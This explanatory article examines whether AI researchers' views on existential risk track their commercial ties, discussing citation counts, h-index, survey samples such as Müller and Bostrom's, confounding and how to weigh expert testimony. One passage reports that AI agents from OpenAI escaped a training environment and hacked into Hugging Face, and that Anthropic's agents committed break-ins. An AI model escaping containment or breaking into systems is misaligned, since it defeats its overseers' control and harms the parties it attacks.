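# Whether AI researchers' views on risk are associated with their commercial ties

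## What does it mean to ask whether commercial ties go with views on risk?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Some think it could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, a danger usually called existential risk. Others think this is very unlikely, or that talking about it draws attention away from harms AI systems already cause. Few outsiders can judge the technical questions themselves, so public arguments tend to turn to who is speaking. Supporters of a view point out that the field's most-cited scientists share it, and opponents reply that the people who hold it have money at stake.

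Researchers face two opposing charges about money. One is that those who play down the risk are protecting their employers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and spent about a decade at Google, made this charge in an interview for One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He thinks many people in the big companies are "downplaying the risks publicly", though he excepted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an overview of why people dismiss the danger, goes further and calls the developers' conflict of interest unquestionable.

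In the other version, people who stress the danger are advertising. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the charge, sorts it into three stories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). One is that the warnings are hype, since a machine clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do a firm's office work. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) both describe warnings as salesmanship. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) extends the accusation from executives to researchers.

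Another explanation is that AI companies use talk of existential risk to distract from present harms. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that tobacco firms sowed doubt about proven harms, whereas AI companies emphasize future catastrophe to make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor by comparison. The last explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Alexander describes a version in which a few large companies win rules that shut out everyone else. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, describes a different version in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), in which company heads market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing law.

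Most of these critics are talking about executives. Part of an executive's job is selling, and researchers at the same company may not share that motive, so evidence about one group does not carry over to the other. Alexander's main reply, however, is about researchers. He writes that experts without company affiliations are just as concerned as experts with them. If he is right, neither accusation holds as a general rule. This is a factual claim, and checking it requires defining some terms.

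### Citation counts and the h-index

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) appealed to eminence by describing two signatories, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as the "top two most cited computer scientists". The notable signatories also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose jobs made critics suspicious of the statement.

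A researcher's citation count is the number of times other papers refer to that researcher's papers, as counted by one named database on one date. Counts differ between databases because none covers everything, and they grow over time.

The h-index, another summary of the same record, is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers each cited at least h times. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. To find it, as *Introducing the H-Index in Telescope Statistics* explains, one ranks the papers from most to least cited and goes down the list until a paper's rank exceeds its number of citations. A researcher whose five papers have 90, 40, 6, 3 and 1 citations has a citation count of 140 and an h-index of 3, because the third paper has at least 3 citations but the fourth has fewer than 4.

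The citation count and the h-index measure different things. If the top paper went from 90 citations to 90,000, the citation count would rise enormously but the h-index would stay at 3. One more citation for the fourth paper would raise the h-index to 4 while adding only one to the count. An h-index of 3 requires at least 9 citations (3 × 3), and Hirsch found that physicists' totals were usually three to five times the square of h. Here the total is more than fifteen times the square. A ratio that high means that a few highly cited papers account for most of the citations, and Hirsch warned that such papers may be a poor guide to the individual if they have many coauthors. He also acknowledged that the h-index undervalues researchers with a few seminal papers.

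### What counts as a commercial tie

A commercial tie is a job, equity, consulting fee, research grant or founder's role that links a researcher to a company with a stake in AI. These ties bind people in different ways. An employee draws a salary and reports to a boss. Consultants and grant holders may work at a university and depend on the company for only part of their income or their laboratory's budget. Founders usually own part of their company. People can also still have equity at stake after they leave a job. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

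A professor can also hold several of these positions at once. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses an article with seventeen authors that called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong AI rules. The paper reports that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs.

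Deciding when a tie counts is harder than deciding what kinds of tie count. Alexander lists Hinton among the experts with no affiliation to a major AI company, and reports in the same passage that Hinton quit Google in 2023. This classification is correct for the period after he resigned, but it would be wrong under a rule that counted past jobs. The choice of rule also affects how Hinton compares with Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's best-known prize) with him and Bengio. LeCun used to lead AI research at Meta, now runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. If only current jobs count, the two men fit the first accusation, since Hinton is worried and has no tie, while LeCun has one and isn't worried. If past jobs count too, both men have ties and still disagree. Either rule is defensible if it applies to everyone.

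Some interests fall outside the definition. *AI Risk Skepticism* lists reputation, prestige and future opportunities alongside funding and stock options. A professor who has never taken a company's money may still hope for a job at one, or may not want to hear that their life's work is dangerous. When researchers with commercial ties are compared with those without, both groups therefore include people with a personal stake in the question.

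### What counts as a view on risk

A view on risk is what a researcher says about how likely or serious harms from AI are. It includes the probability they give to catastrophe and the harms they worry about most, but not the policies they back, although in practice people do not separate the three.

Some researchers state their view of the risk as a probability, and these views seem the easiest to compare because they are numbers. Hinton, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Other researchers decline to give a number. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, who hold that estimating such a probability is not meaningful at all. Recording their answer as zero would misreport it.

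Two people can also be alarmed by the same event for unrelated reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped a training environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported break-ins by its own agents. UW News' *Q&A* (2026) collects responses from five University of Washington researchers. Franziska Roesner was somewhat alarmed, but by companies building complex connected systems without standard safeguards rather than by the idea of a runaway machine. Chirag Shah partly agreed with Gebru that the laboratories are creating a scare to distract from other harms, agreed with Hinton about the security threat, and saw no contradiction. Ryan Calo suspected the timing of the announcements but still found the behaviour concerning. Distrust of AI companies, such as his, is easy to mistake for a low estimate of the danger.

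Researchers' positions on policy don't follow directly from their views on risk. Gebru doubts the claims about extinction and objects to letting companies regulate themselves. Hinton takes extinction very seriously, yet he sees no chance of stopping AI development and puts his hope in research on making powerful systems benevolent. The article with seventeen authors discussed how much evidence should come before regulation, and its position is compatible with almost any estimate of the danger. If company ties did shape the article, that would be evidence about policy positions rather than views on risk.

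Commercial ties could be associated with one kind of view on risk but not others. Company researchers might give the same probability of catastrophe as university researchers but oppose a licensing law that would cost their employer money. Or they might support the law as much as university researchers do but worry about different harms. A study that measured only support for regulation would miss the second difference and make the first look like a disagreement about risk.

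### Association, cause and selection

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pollster asks 100 company researchers and 100 university researchers whether the chance of an existential catastrophe is at least 10%. Thirty of the company researchers and fifty of the university researchers say yes. This gap of 20 percentage points is an association, meaning a difference in views between researchers with and without commercial ties, whatever its cause. The gap alone doesn't show that company money makes people complacent, because the two groups might also work on different things, which could explain the difference.

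| Research topic | Company researchers | Saying yes | University researchers | Saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 20 | 14 | 60 | 42 |
| Other topics | 80 | 16 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 100 | 50 |

In both groups, 70% of safety researchers say yes, compared with 20% of other researchers. The whole gap between the groups arises because the university group contains three times as many safety researchers. Research topic is a confounder here, a third factor that affects both a researcher's ties and their views. Someone drawn to safety work as a student might be more likely to stay in a university and more likely to worry. Seniority could have a similar effect.

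Sorting people by topic is not always the right correction, though. If the company had moved worried employees off safety work and they had stopped worrying in their new posts, the change of topic would be part of how the tie changed their views. Comparing only people who work on the same topic would then hide the effect the pollster was looking for.

Selection could also explain the gap, since researchers' views may affect which jobs they take and whether employers hire them. Worried researchers might refuse the company's offers, or the company might prefer applicants who don't bring the subject up. Polling the same people before and after they join would help to distinguish selection from an effect of the job itself. If 30 of the 100 company researchers said yes before joining and 30 say yes now, the gap existed before they joined. If 50 said yes before and 30 do now, while the university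 figure stayed at 50, it becomes much more likely that the job changed their views.

Alexander reasons along these lines about executives, pointing out that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when the company did not exist and he had no job in technology. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the charge against Elon Musk in a similar way, noting that he gave $10 million towards keeping AI beneficial two years before the accusation it discusses. Amodei's case is stronger because his worry came before the company and so cannot have begun as advertising for it. Neither case settles whether a commercial interest now affects how often or how loudly either man voices an old worry.

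Commercial ties can also strongly affect researchers' views without producing an overall association. If some ties make researchers less worried about risk and others make them more worried, the effects may cancel out in the average.

### Discounting testimony and refuting an argument

Even if commercial ties caused researchers to hold different views on risk, that would not make any of those views false. Whether AI is dangerous depends on the systems and on what people do with them, so an employee whose ties led them to think the risk is low could still be right.

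A commercial tie can change how much a researcher's statement should count when the listener has to take the researcher's word for it. In an invented example, an independent researcher calls an AI system safe in 80 of 100 cases where it is safe and in 20 of 100 where it is dangerous. She is four times as likely to say "safe" when it is true, so a listener who started at 50% confidence that the system is safe should move to 80%. A company researcher under pressure to reassure says "safe" in 95 of 100 safe cases and 76 of 100 dangerous ones. He is only 1.25 times as likely to say it when it is true, so the same listener should move to about 56%. His "safe" is weaker evidence of safety than hers, but it is not evidence of danger. If he says "dangerous", which he does in 5 of 100 safe cases and 24 of 100 dangerous ones, he deserves slightly more belief than she would for the same verdict, because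 he is speaking against his interest.

An argument differs from testimony because it gives reasons that a listener can examine no matter who offers them. In *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026), LeCun gives advice about testimony when he tells people not to listen to chief executives on AI and jobs, since they have a vested interest in talking up what they sell. He also argues that AI does not differ in kind from earlier technological revolutions, and a reader can test that claim against economic history without asking what LeCun's own company does. Hinton argues that an off switch would not protect people from a machine much more intelligent than they are, because it could talk the person at the switch out of using it. His years at Google and his citations bear on how far to take his word, but neither affects whether his argument is sound.

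An argument is harder to separate from the interests of whoever makes it when it rests on facts that only insiders have. Noah Smith, another of the Washington researchers, told UW News that in the hacking incidents the public has heard that the beast got out of its cage but knows too little about the cage. How much the incidents prove depends on what access and tools the agents had and which safeguards were in place. Where an outsider has only the company's account of those details, that part of the argument is testimony, and the company's interest is relevant to how far to trust it.

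## How are citation counts used to pick out leading AI researchers?

People who have to rely on others' judgment about AI risk often look to leading researchers, and citation counts let them find one without understanding the research. Whoever compiles such a list must first choose a database, decide which papers count as AI, work out who wrote them, pick a citation measure and a time period, and set a cutoff. These choices affect who is listed and how many of those listed work for companies.

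### Database, field and authors

Google Scholar tracks citations in journals, books and preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). In November 2025 Bengio became the first person to pass one million citations there. Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record* adds that other databases, such as Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex, rank researchers differently and often give lower totals.

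Citation counts can differ greatly between sources. *Best Computer Science Scientists 2026* (2026), a ranking by the website Research.com, uses figures collected on 12 January 2026, mainly from OpenAlex and CrossRef. Its top-ranked researcher had 651,723 citations and an h-index of 224. This is almost certainly Bengio, who led the previous edition with an h-index of 223, according to the *world online ranking of best computer scientists 2025 report* (2025). His citation count is therefore probably about a third lower in this ranking than in the other source. This may be partly because Research.com counts only work in computer science.

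Citation rankings usually compare researchers within one field because citation totals differ so much between fields. A paper Bengio co-authored in 2014 has more than 105,000 citations, while Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity has 11,000, according to Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025). Ranking within a field requires deciding which work belongs to it. Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science, sorts papers by journal into 21 broad fields, which include computer science but not AI. It has a standard reply for mathematicians who are listed under engineering, and admits that using journals to define fields is "approximate at best".

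Other studies identify AI research or researchers in different ways. *Voices of Innovation* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classified individual papers and found about 3.15 million on AI from 2010 to 2021. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a Reuters Institute study of which AI scholars the news mentions, searched Google Scholar for people who described themselves as specialists in AI or a related topic and had an academic email address. This rule excludes anyone who works only for a company.

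Clarivate next matches papers to people, which is difficult because researchers share names and change addresses when they change jobs. It uses an algorithm and then has staff check email addresses, institutions and coauthors, and sometimes a researcher's own CV. In 2021 it said it had probably still made a few mistakes among about 6,600 people. Clarivate gives every author full credit for joint work, so a paper with three authors and 3,000 citations adds 3,000 to each author's total, instead of the 1,000 it would add if the credit were divided equally.

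### Measure, period and cut-off

Research.com orders its list by h-index. The person in 13th place has 744,059 citations, more than the leader, from about half as many publications. The person in 74th place has 309,833, more than the person in second. Sorting by citation count instead would move both far up the list.

Some rankings use neither measure alone. To make Clarivate's annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, a person needs several papers in the top 1% of their field by citations, according to Duke Today's *Duke Scholars Featured in the Highly Cited Researchers 2026 List* (2026). The Stanford statistician John Ioannidis calculates a single score from citations (excluding self-citations), the h-index and other figures.

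Career citation totals favour people who have been publishing for decades. Clarivate looks only at the last eleven years, so a junior researcher with several recent successes can be selected ahead of a senior one with more citations overall. Ioannidis also publishes single-year rankings, in which positions can change quickly. TU Dortmund's *Prof. Schubert improves in the "most influential scientists"* (2025) reports that one of the university's computer scientists rose from 92,735th across all disciplines in the 2021 data to 28,047th in the 2024 data.

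The top positions in a career ranking can also change quickly. In May 2020, Hinton was ninth and Bengio tenth by h-index in Guide2Research's *World's Top Computer Scientists* (2020), behind Michael Jordan, David Haussler and Takeo Kanade, among others. A year later the same site ranked Bengio second, according to an announcement by Mila (2021), the Montreal institute where he was then scientific director.

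Most lists stop at a round number. In Research.com's 2026 table, the nine people from 45th to 53rd place all have an h-index of 143, so a top 50 would include six of them and leave out three. CSET found that its researchers' figures fell steeply after about 25th place and then declined gradually, so there may be little difference between the last person in a top 100 and the first person left out.

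Some list-makers remove people whose citation counts are high enough to qualify. Clarivate's *2026 Analysis* (2026) describes filters that exclude people who publish at an extreme rate, cite themselves too much or get more than half their citations from coauthors. Clarivate also ignores papers with more than 30 authors. In 2026 it made 7,090 awards, of which 118 were in computer science.

### Three top-100 lists from one set of papers

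CSET used AI papers published by people at US institutions between 2010 and 2021 to make three top-100 lists of researchers, ranked by number of papers, citations and h-index. The lists contain 217 people in total because some appear on more than one. They exclude anyone who published only from outside the US, such as from Montreal, where Bengio works.

Of the 217 researchers, 203 were men, and most were late in their careers or had retired. At least 152 were born or educated outside the United States, including 50 from China. About 74% held university posts while they were publishing. Ten institutions accounted for 62% of the group, and Google had the most people, with 38.

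The three lists differed sharply in how many of their researchers worked in industry. Of the 100 most-cited researchers, 61 did, more than on the other two lists combined. CSET suggests this is because industry papers that have become standard in the field attract so many citations, and it cites a study in which four of the five most-cited AI papers of 2022 came from researchers at leading technology companies. That would also explain why fewer people on the h-index list worked in industry, since a few famous papers raise an h-index very little.

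Choosing America's leading AI researchers by citation count therefore produces a group in which most people have a commercial tie. Company researchers fill less than a third of the places on CSET's other two lists. If the hundred most-cited researchers were more or less worried about AI than the rest of the field, the reason might be their employers or whatever made their papers widely cited.

### Müller and Bostrom's TOP100

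In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups about the future of AI. They chose one group, which they called the TOP100, by citation count. They took the 100 most cited authors in AI over "all years" on Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013 and replaced those who had died with the next authors in the ranking. They describe the group as senior, older than the average academic and mostly technical.

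The other groups came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, and the Greek association for AI researchers (EETN). Everyone was asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then had to assume such machines existed and divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

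| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Mean probability of "extremely bad" | Mean probability of bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% | 31% |

The most-cited researchers expected human-level AI about a decade later than the AGI group did. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after that was 50%, compared with 90% in the AGI group. They gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, which is a third of the AGI group's figure but still far from dismissing the risk.

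The TOP100's answers were close to those of the Greek association, whose members are published researchers but were not chosen for their citations. Müller and Bostrom see a divide between theoretical and technical groups, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also say the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences do technical work.

The headline finding of Müller and Bostrom's survey, that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, depends heavily on who was in the sample. About two-thirds of the replies came from the PT-AI and AGI groups, whose members had attended conferences that one or both authors had organized or hosted. The most-cited researchers who replied put the chance at 21%.

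Even that figure comes from only 29 people, so it could be skewed by non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. The average for all 100 would be about 4% if the 71 who didn't reply would have put the chance of catastrophe at 2% on average, and about 17% if they would have put it at 20%.

Müller and Bostrom knew that people who didn't reply might hold different views from those who did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the PT-AI conference, told them he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". To check for a difference, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of the TOP100's non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply. Two did, and both expected human-level AI earlier than the group's average. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, and the check compared only their predicted dates, so it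 doesn't show whether non-respondents had different views on the risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom used surveys like this in his book *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained that they were the book's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive, and then surveyed AI researchers himself. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, argues that the book was influential because of its reasoning about the danger, and that no poll could replace that reasoning.

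### "Most cited" in publicity

Campaigners who call someone the most cited usually don't say how the citations were counted. When the Center for AI Safety announced the extinction statement in May 2023, it described Hinton and Bengio as the two most-cited computer scientists but gave no database or date. It also called Dawn Song, of the University of California, Berkeley, the most-cited scholar in computer security and privacy.

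A year later, 25 authors writing in the journal *Science* called for stronger government action on AI. The University of Oxford promoted their paper in much the same way, in a release titled *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Hinton was now described as "the world's most-cited computer scientist", and Song as the most-cited scholar in *AI* security and privacy, a different field from the year before. The late Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, was described as the world's most-cited economist. The release opened by calling all 25 authors leading AI scientists, although they included Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

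These descriptions may all have been accurate when they appeared, but they go out of date. Yoshua Bengio's website now lists him as the most-cited computer scientist and the most-cited living scientist in any field. His million citations on Google Scholar in November 2025 support the first claim for that database. The title is also easier to award in narrow fields, because each of the dozens of specialities in computer science has its own most-cited researcher, and a publicist can choose the speciality after seeing who has signed.

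Universities and institutes also use rankings to advertise themselves. The University of Pittsburgh's *Multiple SCI and ISP Faculty Members Rank Among Top U.S. and World* (2026) announces that fourteen members of one school appear in Research.com's tables. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, told *Nature* that he doesn't think universities should use citation rankings for marketing.

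### Which researchers the news mentions

The public mostly hears from researchers other than the most cited. The Reuters Institute took the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in each of the United Kingdom and the United States, and counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned them up to September 2019. It found no statistically significant relationship between citations and mentions. The ten most-cited scholars in the US had about 20% of the US group's citations but under 4% of its mentions, and more than half of the 300 scholars had never been mentioned.

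Company ties predicted mentions much better. The 49 of the 300 scholars who had an industry affiliation (16%) received 64.8% of the mentions and 18.3% of the citations. After adjusting for citations, gender, career length and academic field, the institute estimated that an industry affiliation was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, but it warned that these estimates were very uncertain.

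The institute offers two explanations for why people with commercial ties dominated the coverage of these scholars. Technology companies have large press offices, and some of the journalists it interviewed admitted that they regularly wrote stories from press releases. Companies also hire prominent academics, so these people may have been famous before they took the job. The study did not record what anyone said about risk, so it does not show whether their message differed from that of their less famous colleagues.

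The 16% is also far below CSET's finding that 61 of the 100 most-cited US researchers worked in industry. Both groups are highly cited, but the Reuters Institute required an academic email address, whereas CSET accepted company researchers. The studies also used different databases and dates, and the Reuters Institute included the UK. Depending on the list, either a small minority or a clear majority of top AI researchers have company ties.

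### A list chosen by opinion

In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in reply to the writer Ramez Naam. Naam had asked what real AI researchers thought of the danger, and his answer relied on a few sceptics. One was Michael Littman of Brown University, who called predictions of computers turning on people "simply not realistic" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Alexander accused Naam of cherry-picking and offered a "counter-list" of prestigious researchers.

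To get onto the list, a researcher had to be a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers, or a respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have made several strong statements in support of a near-term singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI), extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. Twelve people qualified, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Two, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, were dead. Not everyone on the list was worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed it.

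Because the last condition excludes researchers who don't hold such views, the list can't be used to work out what share of leading researchers do. Suppose there were 200 researchers of sufficient prestige. Alexander could have published the same 12 names whether only those 12 held such views or 190 did and he happened to know of only those 12. Naam's handful of sceptics has the same defect.

Alexander's list of twelve names does refute a stronger claim he said he kept hearing, that no real expert took the danger seriously, because a few good counterexamples are enough to disprove it. He didn't present the list as a poll. For experts' views more broadly, he cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, but warned that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to answer it.

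Others were less careful with the list. Within days, Krakovna (2015) recommended it as a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions. Her article, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, and quoted the list's admission rule in full directly below the recommendation.

Signatures on an open statement have the same limitation, since people who disagree don't sign. Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence extinction statement, but the signatures don't show what most of the next hundred researchers in the ranking thought. Finding out would require choosing the hundred before knowing their opinions and then getting answers from nearly all of them. Müller and Bostrom chose a group this way, but too few of its members answered.

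## Does a high citation count make someone an authority on AI risk?

Even if all of the hundred most-cited AI researchers answered a survey, their answers would deserve special weight only if highly cited researchers know more than others about the risk. Citation counts are a flawed measure even of technical influence.

### Faults in the count

Giving every author full credit for joint work favours people on large teams. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) mentions the paper that introduced PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library created by Meta. That paper has 21 authors, and those who wrote a small part of the code gain as many citations from it as those who led the project. Papers with more authors also collect more citations. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024)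 found this pattern in about 149,000 conference papers, even after adjusting for seniority, subfield and year. Joining many teams also raises an author's citation count. The top author in CSET's *Voices of Innovation* averaged 75 papers a year, and CSET acknowledges doubts about whether anyone can contribute meaningfully to so many.

One paper can make up a large share of a researcher's citations. The 2014 paper that Bengio co-authored accounts for about a tenth of his citations on Google Scholar. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations. A researcher with thirty such papers would have 2,580 citations, about a fortieth of the 2014 paper's count.

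Subfields differ in size and in how much their members cite. Gnewuch and Ruas list the h5-index (the h-index for papers from the last five years) of each conference they studied. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has an h5-index of 422, and SIGIR, which covers information retrieval, has 90. CVPR also published five times as many of the papers in their data as SIGIR, which explains part of the gap. But Liang and colleagues found that individual vision papers also attracted more citations than robotics papers after adjusting for team size and seniority.

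These differences matter because the people who study AI risk most closely work in a small subfield. Safety made up 2% of AI research, according to CSET figures reported by OODA Loop. Safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, which helps researchers who published early, since many newcomers have few earlier papers to cite. Even so, a career spent on safety is unlikely to bring as many citations as one popular method for recognizing images.

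Analysts can correct for field by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same subject, type and year, but this doesn't remove the advantage of a fashionable topic. Amin Erfanmanesh's *The Citation Advantage of AI-Related Publications*, in Science Editor, covers 44,640 publications from 2023 and 2024 with AI terms in their titles. The median publication had 2.2 times the citations expected in its subject, and in philosophy the median was 6.1 times. A philosopher who starts writing about AI can therefore overtake other philosophers in citations because of the topic alone. Erfanmanesh warns that the advantage may tempt authors to put AI keywords in the titles of papers that aren't about AI.

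Even Clarivate's checks probably miss some misattributed or purchased citations, but a few hundred of these would make no difference to a famous researcher with several hundred thousand. They could matter near the cut-off of a long list, where many people have almost the same score.

### Company papers attract more citations

Three studies found that company papers attract more citations than university papers, so these faults could bias a comparison between the two groups rather than mostly add noise to it.

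Gnewuch and Ruas took 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and used the acknowledgements to work out who had funded them.

| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas's headline figures make the gap look wider. They report that 12% of company-funded papers achieved high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, a ratio that tends to fall as a group grows. For example, 100 papers with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 citations have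 an h-index of 50, which is 50% of the papers. The 50 papers among them with an even number of citations have an h-index of 34, or 68% of the papers, although they are no better cited on the whole. The company-funded group is by far the smallest, so part of its lead in the headline figures comes from its size, which doesn't skew the medians in this way.

Funding also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%. Acknowledgements are an incomplete record of funding. If company employees write a paper and thank no funder, it counts as unfunded, which probably hides some of the companies' lead in citations.

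Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption* (2026), an undergraduate project at the University of Hong Kong, sorted papers by where their authors worked. They compared 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 by their citations in the first five years and by a disruption index. The index is meant to distinguish papers that redirect research from papers that add to an existing line of work. Its standard formula is

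D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that all the later papers used the new paper and ignored what it was built on. A score of −1 means that they all cited it together with its predecessors.

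Chow and Poon then estimated each kind of team's chance of producing a paper in the top 10% for its year.

| Authors | Chance of top 10% for citations | Chance of top 10% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| University only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Mixed | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Company only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

A company paper was about twice as likely as a university paper to be among the most cited, but less likely to be among the most disruptive. Liang and colleagues also found that, among papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the top 10% by citations. Adjusting for team size, seniority, subfield and year removed only about 30% of the average citation gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.

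Liang and colleagues found that company papers scored 42% higher on disruption on average, the opposite of Chow and Poon's finding. They studied conference papers and compared averages, whereas Chow and Poon included journal articles and preprints and looked at the top tenth. The disruption index is also a weak guide to influence, because a paper with a single citation gets the maximum score if nobody else cites its references. It is therefore unclear whether company or university papers do more to redirect the field. The finding that company papers get more citations is much firmer, and the rankings count citations.

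Liang and colleagues suspect that company papers are cited more because companies have more data, computing power and staff. Companies may also tend to cite each other, but the evidence is mixed. Liang and colleagues found that company teams favoured other companies' papers more than university teams favoured other universities'. Gnewuch and Ruas, who grouped papers by funder, found that the preference for citing papers with the same type of funder was weakest among company-funded papers. Companies may also hire people who are already famous. Across CSET's three lists, 27% of the researchers had industry affiliations when they published the papers CSET counted, and by September 2022, 34% worked only in industry.

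A list of the most-cited researchers will contain a larger share of people with commercial ties than the field as a whole. Suppose that of 1,000 papers, 920 come from universities, 50 from mixed teams and 30 from companies. At Chow and Poon's rates, the 100 most-cited papers would include about 86 from universities, 8 from mixed teams and 6 from companies. Papers with company authors would make up 8% of all the papers but 14% of the 100 most cited. CSET's most-cited list showed that the imbalance can be much larger in a ranking of people. If commercial ties affect views on risk, a poll of the most-cited researchers will reflect that effect more strongly than a poll of the whole field. A pollster could reduce the problem by ranking company and university researchers separately.

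### Building AI and judging its effects

One of the most-cited papers in Liang and colleagues' data introduced Adam, a common method for training neural networks. Researchers cite the paper mainly because they have used the method. The citations are good evidence that the paper's authors know how to make AI systems work, but researchers who cite it are not endorsing anything the authors may have said about catastrophe.

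The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what future systems can do, whether their developers can control them, who uses them, and how companies and governments respond. Someone who has spent decades training neural networks should have an advantage in judging the first two, although in one survey of AI researchers, citation counts did not predict when respondents expected human-level AI. The other two are questions about economics, politics and security, and a skilled AI researcher may not have studied any of these subjects.

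### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A citation count fits best under appraisals, since each citation is a small sign that another researcher found the work useful.

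A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but Goldman thinks novices can still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that a quick and polished speaker may only look better informed. A novice who watches Hinton and LeCun debate can apply Goldman's test without knowing their citation counts.

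Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems when they haven't reached their views independently. In the earlier example, an independent researcher's verdict that a system is safe moves a listener from 50% confidence to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same verdict, the listener should move to about 94%. But if the second expert would agree with her nine times out of ten whether she was right or wrong, his agreement should leave the listener at 80%. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman adds that people in one field have very commonly been influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

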